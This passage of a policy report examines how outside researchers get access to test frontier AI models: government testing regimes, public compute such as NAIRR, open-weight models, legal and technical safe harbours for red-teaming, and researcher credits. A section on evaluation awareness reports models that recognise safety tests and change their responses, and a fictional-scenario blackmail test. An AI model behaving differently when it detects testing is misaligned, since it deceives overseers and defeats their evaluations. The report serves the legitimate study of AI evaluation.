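As a partial remedy for the executive order, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' assessments should help catch technical errors, but they offer less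 protection against political pressure because the centres would depend on government funding.

The EU's approach spreads control over testing more widely. Developers appoint the evaluators under the code of practice, and the Commission can bring in independent experts under Article 92 of the AI Act. A developer might choose a friendly evaluator, and the Commission has its own political interests, but neither controls all the testing.

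### Secrecy

On 3 August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework tests hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was still secret more than a month later (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Members of Congress had meanwhile begun asking why the American centre no longer published its results.

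There are good reasons to keep some details of government testing secret. Detailed tests of hacking or weapons knowledge could help an attacker, and developers could train models on leaked questions. But these reasons apply mostly to the test tasks, and don't justify withholding from the public which models the government has tested or what general standard it used.

Britain's experience suggests that a state tester can publish a good deal. The AI Security Institute publicly reported how GPT-5.5 performed on the simulated network attack and that it had broken the model's safeguards, which let outsiders question OpenAI's release. The Associated Press draws a comparison with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards.

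### State capacity

Governments would also need enough skilled people to use their access. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, although the United States has most of the leading developers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The British institute has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but they warn against overstretching its specialists. A legal duty to test every frontier model would make that harder to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic released three models on 22 September alone, and the institute's most thorough tests take several weeks. If the law required testing without providing enough staff, developers might face delays or receive hurried approvals.

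Governments could reduce the burden by setting the standards and leaving much of the testing to others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service certify British evaluation companies that meet requirements the institute helps to write. New evaluators could save money by building on Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, which other institutes and private groups already use. Leaving other tests to private companies would give the institute more time for those that need classified information. But the companies would still depend on developers for access unless the law required developers to provide it to them too.

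The institute itself wrote that the science was too immature for evaluations to certify a model as safe. More staff would not solve that problem, so no tester could honestly give a pass or fail verdict, even if a law required one.

### Academics and other countries

None of the five measures gives university researchers a right to test a model. Under the EU code, academic experience can qualify someone as an evaluator, but the developer still decides whom to appoint. An American laboratory that wanted to become a trusted partner would not know what criteria to meet. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what the applicant does. Publishing them would make selection fairer, but the order directs early access mainly to companies that defend critical systems rather than to independent research. Public compute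 and safe harbours would help academics more directly.

Most governments are also outsiders. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like the British institute. Transformer reported that when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, foreign central banks and intelligence agencies worried that they were at a disadvantage. According to Bloomberg, the US government temporarily stopped Anthropic later in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

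American officials can reasonably want to fix their own systems before a powerful hacking tool spreads. But banks and hospitals elsewhere run much of the same software, and their governments need time to prepare too. Joint testing would help, and Britain and the United States agreed in the early days of the voluntary system to work on it. The EU can also use access to its market as leverage. A smaller country has much less to bargain with, and would probably have to rely on whatever results Britain, the EU or the United States chose to share.

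## The case for public computing power and open-weight models

Countries with little bargaining power can also download an open-weight model and test it on their own chips, as can most universities, and neither the developer nor a foreign government can stop them. Supporters of this approach want governments to pay for shared computers for researchers, and to rely on models whose weights anyone can keep.

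Open weights make it much simpler for evaluators to access a model, as a US government assessment shows. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Twenty-two days later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on the model's abilities, safeguards and security. CAISI did not need an agreement with Z.ai to run the tests or approval to publish the results.

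Researchers with the weights can also study a model's internals. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) told the US government that research on the internals of reasoning models had moved to DeepSeek R1. They thought OpenAI's reasoning models were better, but OpenAI did not let outsiders examine their internals. The group was asking for public money for such research, and two of its four members helped found Goodfire and Transluce. Still, researchers had a clear reason to choose a model whose internals they could study.

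Finally, researchers can share everything, including their code, their prompts and the model's internal activity, because no confidentiality agreement covers it. This should make it easier for others to repeat the work.

### How the National AI Research Resource works

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies, companies and nonprofits contribute computing time, data, software and access to models, which the programme matches with researchers. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. NSF counts 13 other agencies and 28 outside partners. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its cloud, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Some smaller contributions are more directly relevant to evaluation, such as IBM's datasets and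 benchmarks for AI safety and MLCommons' platform for testing AI systems.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explains how the programme allocates computing time. A researcher at an American institution submits a proposal of up to three pages, much of which must justify the amount of computing requested. At least two reviewers read each proposal in a roughly monthly round. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines, sometimes for less time than requested. Applicants hear within three months, and those who succeed need another one to three weeks to get started. They have 12 months to use the time and must share their results openly.

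The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests, but the programme doesn't pay for the research, so a group with no money for staff gets little from it.

Three months is too slow for a test before release, when the evaluator may have the model for a week, but it is acceptable for a long study of an open-weight model. NAIRR has also added a start-up award, which takes two weeks to approve and gives a project up to three months on one machine.

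The matching committee raises a different problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide models through NAIRR, so their representatives could see a proposal to test those models. Applicants who want only government machines can ask the programme to hide their proposal from the companies. This sensible protection works well for open-weight evaluation, but it can't help applicants who need a company's credits.

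Researchers have complained about this kind of system before. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) describes AI researchers who work from one conference deadline to the next and cannot rely on a shared queue to run their jobs in time. Much of their work is exploratory, so they struggle to predict in a proposal how much computing it will take. Many groups therefore prefer a small cluster of their own, even though graduate students then spend their time fixing it.

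NAIRR has still grown quickly. It had served about 400 research teams and educators after 18 months, and by September 2026 NSF reported more than 800 research projects. These totals don't show how many projects evaluate AI models. The first 35 included research on the safety of language models, but also on identifying agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The programme suggests benchmarking existing models as one use, and one of its six focus areas includes interpretability, security and trust, but it reserves no share of its machines for any of this work.

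The machines are small by industry standards. The federally funded systems that Michael and Middelkoop list had 1,360 chips of the H100 generation in September 2025, along with many older ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using nearly 1,300 times as many H100-equivalents by the end of that year. NAIRR's users also share at least some of the federally funded systems with other scientists.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its tasks include building a single national portal, training and supporting users, and coordinating the organisations that provide resources (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

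The award will not give the centre money to buy or run the computers that researchers use, according to the competition rules, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The centre also can't fund its own research projects or hold competitions to select and pay for new resources. The award averages $7 million a year and should make the existing machines easier to find and use, but any extra capacity has to come from other budgets or donors.

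Donors are not entirely dependable. In September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". These included the largest single contribution of computing time with a published price. The reason may be harmless, but new applicants still couldn't use the services. The programme removes resources once it has committed them to projects, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility, ALCF.

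### What became of OpenAI's credits

Of the companies' pledges to the NAIRR pilot, OpenAI's came closest to supporting outside evaluation. At the pilot's launch, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. Anthropic's offer was for ten researchers working on climate change.

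NSF still lists OpenAI's offer, and OpenAI was among the available providers in September 2025, but NSF doesn't report how much of the offer researchers have spent. The easiest uses to trace are not evaluations. Researchers at the University of Michigan used OpenAI's models through NAIRR to look for energy-storage materials, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. One sample application in Michael and Middelkoop's training is for $16,000 of GPT-4o credits to answer questions from users of a public data portal. $1 million would cover about 60 projects of that size.

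Some of the money may well have gone to evaluations. NAIRR publishes each project's abstract and the resources it received, so someone could look for evaluation projects, though a project may not have spent all it was allocated. Even if researchers used every dollar, the pledge would have given them access to the models only as OpenAI chose to offer them, and not to the weights.

### Britain, Europe and California

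Other governments have built or planned similar programmes, with different amounts of hardware and different users in mind.

| Programme | Capacity | Who can use it | Status in late 2026 | Set aside for safety or evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | 1,360 H100-generation chips on federal systems in September 2025, plus older chips and donated services | Researchers and educators at American institutions, and some small companies with federal grants | Moving from a pilot to a permanent programme | A focus area, but no fixed share |
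| AI Research Resource (Britain) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Isambard-AI in Bristol, plus a smaller machine in Cambridge | British researchers and smaller companies | Running, with a government plan to expand it twentyfold by 2030 | The government promised the AI Security Institute priority access |
| AI Factories (European Union) | At least 19 sites linked to public supercomputers, the largest with about 24,000 GH200 chips | Start-ups, other companies and researchers in the EU and associated countries | Some sites running, others still under construction | No fixed share |
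| CalCompute (California) | None yet | Not settled | A plan, with a report to the legislature due by 1 January 2027 | Safe AI is one of its aims, but it has no fixed share |

Britain has the clearest link between public computing power and evaluation. Isambard-AI alone has four times as many chips of that generation as the federal NAIRR systems had, and AI Security Institute staff have used it to test software for studying the largest open models. But priority access goes to a government body, and independent evaluators have to apply like any other researcher. Europe has much more hardware, but it designed the AI Factories mainly to help companies build AI products.

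### How many chips a large model needs

These machines matter to evaluators because the best open-weight models no longer fit on the equipment in an ordinary university laboratory. While a model runs, its chips must hold all its weights in memory. A model with a trillion weights, each taking one byte, fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A common data-centre chip has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least 13 chips. That leaves only 40 GB for intermediate results and a record of the text so far, and long documents or many simultaneous requests can need far more.

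To fit the same model onto four such chips, a researcher would have to compress each weight to about two and a half bits. That would leave no working memory, and the researcher would be testing a model rather different from the original.

The number of chips depends heavily on how many bytes each weight takes. The table gives the minimum number of chips for a model with a trillion weights and for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

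| Bytes per weight | One trillion weights | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB, 25 chips | 5,600 GB, 70 chips |
| 1 | 1,000 GB, 13 chips | 2,800 GB, 35 chips |
| 0.5 | 500 GB, 7 chips | 1,400 GB, 18 chips |

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token might use any of the weights.

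In practice, evaluators use somewhat more chips than the minimum. The AI Security Institute used *vLLM-Lens*, its tool for studying large models, to run the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 on 16 H100s. The test applied three lie detectors, which read the model's internal activity, to 371 examples in under four and a half minutes, equivalent to about 1.2 hours on one chip. The difficulty for a small group is getting 16 connected chips at once, which a public cluster can provide.

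Other work needs far more. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire recorded the activity of Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-weight model, on 3 billion tokens to find out which concepts the model represents internally. The recordings came to about 33 terabytes after compression, and Goodfire could make them in six hours with ten machines of eight chips each. Purdue University's newest NAIRR system has 80 H100s, so a similar run might occupy all of it. Goodfire also had to modify the software that serves the model, which takes engineers that most academic groups don't have.

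### Sharing one copy of a model

Researchers can avoid much of this cost by sharing a copy of the model that someone else keeps running. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues built such a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), with NSF funding and described it in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). Their survey of 184 papers on the internals of AI models found that 61% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on a general knowledge test. Much better open models were available by then, so they concluded that hardware and engineering problems were part of the reason researchers used weaker ones.

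A researcher who uses NDIF writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with a free program called NNsight. The code specifies which of the model's internal values to read or change. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, which already has the model loaded across several chips. NDIF carries out the operations while the model processes the researcher's text, then sends back only the values the researcher asked to save. It can serve other people from the same copy of the model at the same time. In one small demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues switched on three of a model's artificial neurons, and the model completed a sentence with something like "lie" instead of "truth".

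On an ordinary supercomputer, each group would have to reserve chips and load its own copy of the weights, even for a one-second experiment. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for research and teaching by people with an American affiliation or collaborator. The service runs on Delta, a public supercomputer in Illinois.

But users can study only the models that the host can run. The largest model featured in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, although users can request others. The AI Security Institute's researchers built their own tool partly because existing ones were too slow for the newest models or couldn't run them at all. They consider NNsight more flexible than their tool, and NNsight's developers were already working on a much faster version. Shared hosting is probably the cheapest way to give many academics white-box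 access, if public funding keeps the models up to date.

### The strongest models are closed

The most capable models are closed, so public computers can't run them without the developer's help. For example, no amount of public computing power would have let outsiders test the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

The gap between open models and released closed ones is fairly small. The AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer for extended attacks than for narrow tasks. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by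 eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Early impressions can make the gap look smaller than it is. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said it might rival the best American systems. The British and American institutes tested it within days, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier models. The news site Forkast (2026) reported that it scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in browser software, compared with an average of 76% for leading American models.

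A six-month delay matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a new model is safe to release, but much less to someone studying why models deceive their users or whether a particular kind of test works.

Supporters of open-weight research therefore reply that methods developed on open models carry over to closed ones. The best evidence concerns models that behave better when they recognise a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tested a remedy called a steering vector. Researchers record a model's internal activity on two contrasting texts, such as one about a test and one about real use, and subtract one recording from the other. They then add the difference to the model's activity as it runs, so that it behaves as if nobody were testing it. Anthropic has used the same kind of method on one of its closed models. When the company suppressed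 the model's recognition of a test, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to its report, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

Outsiders can't repeat that experiment on Claude, but the AI Security Institute tried the method on GLM-5, an open model with about 750 billion weights. For comparison, its researchers used steering vectors unrelated to tests, such as one representing the difference between putting a book on the top shelf and the bottom shelf. According to *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-written summary by Smith, these vectors changed how often the model used blackmail in a fictional scenario about as much as the targeted vectors did. The researchers still thought Anthropic had probably detected something real, but they wanted more work before anyone relied on the method.

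Open weights were therefore useful for checking a method that a developer had used to support claims about its closed model. The open model's size also mattered, because the institute's researchers had seen signs that GLM-5 changed its behaviour in tests but had not found this in smaller models. A group limited to four chips might have concluded there was nothing to study.

Findings about one model don't transfer to others as easily as methods do. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that when a Singapore laboratory tested several Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, and GLM 5.1 did so 39% of the time. If two open models of the same generation differ that much, neither figure is a good guide to what GPT-6.2 or Claude would do.

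Another reply is that developers could place closed weights in a secure public facility. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposed that NDIF or a similar service act as a neutral host. Researchers would send experiments to the model, as they already do with open models, without ever receiving the weights. Most experiments need to return only small results, so the host could limit how much data leaves the facility. Bau suggests that copying a very large model under such a limit would take all users' combined bandwidth for months or years, which a watchful host would notice.

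A public host would give evaluators deeper access to closed models and, unlike testing on the developer's own servers, would not require the developer to see the questions. But the weights would then be in one more place where they could be stolen, and a limit on downloads would not protect against a dishonest employee or a break-in at the host. Developers would also have to agree, since no law or code that governments have adopted so far requires them to deposit weights with a public body. NDIF currently advertises only open models.

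### The misuse objection

Evaluators like open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them, and critics consider them dangerous for the same reason. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it where no company can see how it is used. Bau, who wants more openness, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published. People used it to make sexual images of children, and the company had no practical way to stop them.

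Kimi K3 made the objection more pressing. Forkast reports that the British and American institutes found its safeguards did not block offensive hacking, and that Moonshot planned to release the weights four days later. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models. On one difficult set of exercises, the model matched the level closed models first reached in early 2026.

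Open models lag behind closed ones, which offers some protection because defenders can use the stronger closed models to fix software flaws first. That protection weakens as the gap shrinks, and it helps little against biological weapons because nobody can immunize people against a new disease in a few months.

The objection applies much less to paying for public computers than to publishing weights. A British or American university that runs Kimi K3 adds almost nothing to the danger, because criminals can already download it. Governments can therefore fund the study of existing open models without encouraging companies to release more powerful ones.

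Research on open-weight models depends on companies that may stop releasing them. Many of the most capable open models come from Chinese developers, which can keep their next model closed for commercial or political reasons. Evaluators would keep the copies they had, but each year they would learn less from them about the models most people use.

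## The case for protecting anyone who tests a released model

Supporters of safe harbours want any competent researcher to be able to test the most widely used models without risking a ban or a lawsuit. They argue that a few approved evaluators cannot look for every kind of harm in products with millions of users.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) turns this argument into a detailed proposal. It lists flaws that outsiders found in models already on sale. For example, safeguards failed in less widely used languages, and customers could use some companies' fine-tuning services to remove a model's safety training without being detected. The list shows that uninvited researchers find serious flaws, though it doesn't prove that approved evaluators would have missed them.

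Developers also have more control over research than social media companies do. Anyone can read a public post, but a chatbot's answers are private, so a researcher without an account has little to study.

### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic may suspend or close an account if it suspects a violation. In an earlier version, Anthropic threatened to do so only if it learned that a user had broken the rules.

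OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". They also ban reverse engineering and automatic extraction of data or outputs. OpenAI's 2025 agreement for businesses and API customers also bans bypassing safeguards, but allows customers to extract data in the ways the service permits.

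These clauses target criminals and competitors, but they also describe ordinary safety research, because a tester has to try to get past a model's safeguards to find out whether they work.

Location can also rule a researcher out. Anthropic and OpenAI serve only certain countries, and Anthropic forbids its customers to give access to people elsewhere, so a researcher in an unsupported country can't borrow a colleague's account. Governments can add their own restrictions, and no promise from Anthropic could have protected foreign researchers from the temporary US ban on their using its latest models. The ban covered Claude Fable 5 within a week of its public launch, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*.

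### Bans and lawsuits

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work, but withheld most of the details to protect them. They do describe the case of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it hard to open new accounts.

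Other researchers described subtler effects, such as choosing less sensitive topics to avoid trouble or sharing findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone too worried to start. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. The paper therefore shows that bans happen, but not how often.

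A lawsuit is less likely than a ban but could cost much more. The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. A company might argue that jailbreaking a model does this. In 2024 OpenAI tried to get the New York Times' copyright lawsuit dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. But most of the legal threats against researchers that Longpre and colleagues cite come from older disputes over computer security and social media.

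Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy gives researchers no right they can enforce in court and does not stop a company from suing. It also may not cover much AI research, because a flaw such as giving racist answers is not necessarily a security flaw.

Copyright law now looks like a smaller danger than when Longpre and colleagues wrote. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical protections on copyrighted works. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, reasoned that the harm came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section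 1201 (Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*).

The refusal still helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office also said common research techniques, including jailbreak prompts, do not by themselves violate section 1201. That leaves the companies' own terms as the main obstacle.

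### Two kinds of safe harbour

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for years. A company publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy that says which systems outsiders may test and how to report what they find. Researchers report flaws privately and give the company time to fix them, usually 90 days, before publishing. In return, the company promises not to sue. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* argues that this promise has to be explicit because the law is unclear. HackerOne runs reporting programmes for many companies, so it has a commercial interest in the practice.

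Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to make two promises to researchers. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms that forbid it, and not sue under computer-misuse or copyright law. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and stop if they came across someone else's data. The protection would cover everything the usage policy normally bans, such as testing whether the model will produce hate speech. It could not protect anyone from criminal charges, such as those for generating certain images, which is a crime in some places even for research.

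Longpre and colleagues consider it especially important that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that decision for themselves in their existing policies on security research, so a researcher who embarrassed either company would have had to rely on its goodwill.

The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, because a developer that has promised not to sue a researcher can still cut off their access halfway through an experiment. Developers would also promise not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research and to reinstate any they suspended by mistake. They could either let a trusted outside body approve researchers in advance or set up a fair appeals process for those they suspend.

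In 2025 Longpre and other researchers followed this with a proposal for coordinated reporting of AI flaws. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had argued in 2023 that the norms for reporting security flaws should eventually apply to reports of misaligned AI too. Under those norms, the person who finds a flaw gives the company time to fix it, and the company does not retaliate. Coordination would be useful because a trick that works on one company's model may work on others, and a private report to one developer leaves the rest exposed.

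### What researchers asked for

A safe harbour protects the access a researcher already has, which for closed models is mostly black-box. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access researchers need. They sorted access into five categories: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, changing those internals, and having background information such as its training data.

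The answers depended heavily on the field. Researchers who measured a model's behaviour could often manage with sampling, preferably after fine-tuning the model for the task. Interpretability researchers often needed to read and change a model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects on abilities that only the largest models have because they couldn't get suitable access. Others couldn't explain the results they observed because they knew too little about how the company had trained the model.

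Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted researchers with relevant projects. It would add these features to the usual sampling:

- clear information about the model's identity, size and training
- the probabilities behind each output, and a choice of methods for picking the next token
- versions that stay available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning, with details of how it works
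- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

The study predates today's reasoning models and agents, so its list of what evaluators need is probably too short now, but ordinary customers have since gained some of the features on it. By July 2025 OpenAI offered fine-tuning by reinforcement learning through its public API. Anthropic offers fine-tuning only as a preview through Amazon's cloud.

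Bucknall and Trager's proposal would give a smaller group much deeper access than a safe harbour would. The two are compatible, and Longpre and colleagues call the technical safe harbour a precondition for broader participation at any depth of access.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

Before Longpre and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour for security research to include "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a summary of the paper, reports that none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection.

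In January 2026 HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any company can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. This resembles the legal safe harbour of 2024. But Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI, for instance, chooses the members of its testing network and which of them to call on, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year.

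Anthropic allows jailbreak researchers two exceptions to its ban. They can apply to a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, or they can ask for an exemption if they already work closely with an Anthropic employee. The second route excludes researchers who lack that connection, even if their projects are equally good, which supports the 2024 paper's complaint that access often depends on whom a researcher knows.

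Lawmakers have done less. disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, examined ten American state bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found no safe harbour in any of them. Four of the bills have become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills regulate large developers, and some require audits, but their few references to "good faith" don't cover independent testing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, doesn't cover independent testing either.

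California requires its emergency services office to let any member of the public report a critical AI safety incident. Outside testers can therefore report their most serious findings, but the requirement does not protect the testing that produced them.

The closest thing to official American support is draft guidance from January 2025, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that developers adopt a disclosure policy and a safe harbour for good-faith safety researchers. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not finalised it by August 2026.

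### Credits for researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI give some researchers free API credits. Each company's standard offer was $1,000 when the Future of Life Institute compared developers in July 2025, and neither has changed. The institute found no such support at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It listed mentoring but no credits at Google DeepMind.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,000, and more in rare cases | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months |
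| Who can apply | Researchers on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research |
| Countries | Those where Claude is available | Those where OpenAI offers its API |
| Review | First Monday of each month | March, June, September and December |
| Models | Standard public models | Public models |
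| Exemption from the usage policy | None | None |

The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to those it rejects. At OpenAI, successful applicants usually wait four to six weeks after the quarterly review. Someone who just misses the March review might get the credits in July or August, by which time OpenAI may have replaced the model they wanted to test.

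The sum is enough for a student's pilot study but not for long agent tasks repeated many times. One sample application to the public NAIRR programme asked for 16 times as much. Anthropic has offered more in other fields, with up to $20,000 for scientists who use Claude in their own research, according to UBC ARC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). Scientific projects may use more tokens, but the difference suggests that Anthropic could have set a higher limit for the safety programme.

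The conditions are a bigger problem than the amount, because OpenAI and Anthropic both fund some research for which researchers could lose their accounts. On its application page, OpenAI invites research into how people could misuse its systems, including attempts to attack them, but reminds applicants that its usage policies still apply. A researcher who loses an account because of such work can appeal. Anthropic warns that it will take its usual action whenever an organisation's prompts break the rules too often.

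### Could attackers pose as researchers?

The main objection to safe harbours is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. A developer that sees someone trying to extract weapon instructions can't easily tell whether the person wants to report the flaw or exploit it. NIST's draft makes the same point about hacking, where legitimate research and misuse can look alike without more context.

But developers that treat everyone as a suspect hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 breach, safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts to analyse the attack, so its staff had to use an open-weight model instead, according to disclose.io. A technical safe harbour would not have solved this, since it stops the developer from closing an account but doesn't make the model answer.

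Registration is one way to separate the two groups. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers, give them traceable API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Anthropic already verifies users itself in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and those users can get adjusted safeguards.

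People without an institution find many software flaws, but registration works less well for them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that developers might also accept only a few friendly partners. To limit this, disclose.io wants companies to publish what "vetted" means, so that independent researchers can qualify. Hurel and colleagues recommend a shared set of access tiers across the industry, which could spare researchers a different process at each company.

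Review after the fact is fairer to independent researchers. The developer can still suspend a suspicious account, but it has to explain why, hear an appeal and reinstate the researcher if the work was legitimate. An attacker gains almost nothing from the right to appeal, because the account stays suspended until the appeal is decided. But a legitimate researcher may lose several weeks of work while waiting for the decision.

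The legal safe harbour carries even less risk. As in computer security, it depends on what people do rather than who they claim to be, so someone who steals data or never reports the flaw can't use it as a defence. Criminals will also probably look for flaws whether or not they are promised protection from lawsuits.

The comparison with computer security is weaker for the most dangerous subjects. A software flaw usually does no harm until someone exploits it, but a jailbroken model's answer about how to make a pathogen more infectious is dangerous as soon as the wrong person reads it, and a later review can't undo that. For biology and advanced hacking, requiring researchers to register in advance is therefore probably worth the delay. Someone who falsely claims to be studying bias or plagiarism can do much less damage, so developers could reasonably let researchers in those areas start at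 once and check their conduct later.

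## Whether money, time or permission limits outside evaluators most

A public computer mainly saves evaluators money, and a safe harbour gives them permission. Neither helps much if the main limit is something else, such as having the model for only a few days. To find out which limit matters most, it helps to ask what an evaluator could do with a bigger budget, then with a longer test, and then with the developer's full consent.

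### What a run costs

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the same set of benchmarks on each leading model and publishes the cost. A full run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 cost $3,013.30, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. In June, a run on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, twice as much as one on Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The June figures are probably too high by the company's current method, because about a week later it began to include discounts for cached input (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Cached input is text that the model has already processed, and developers charge much less for it.

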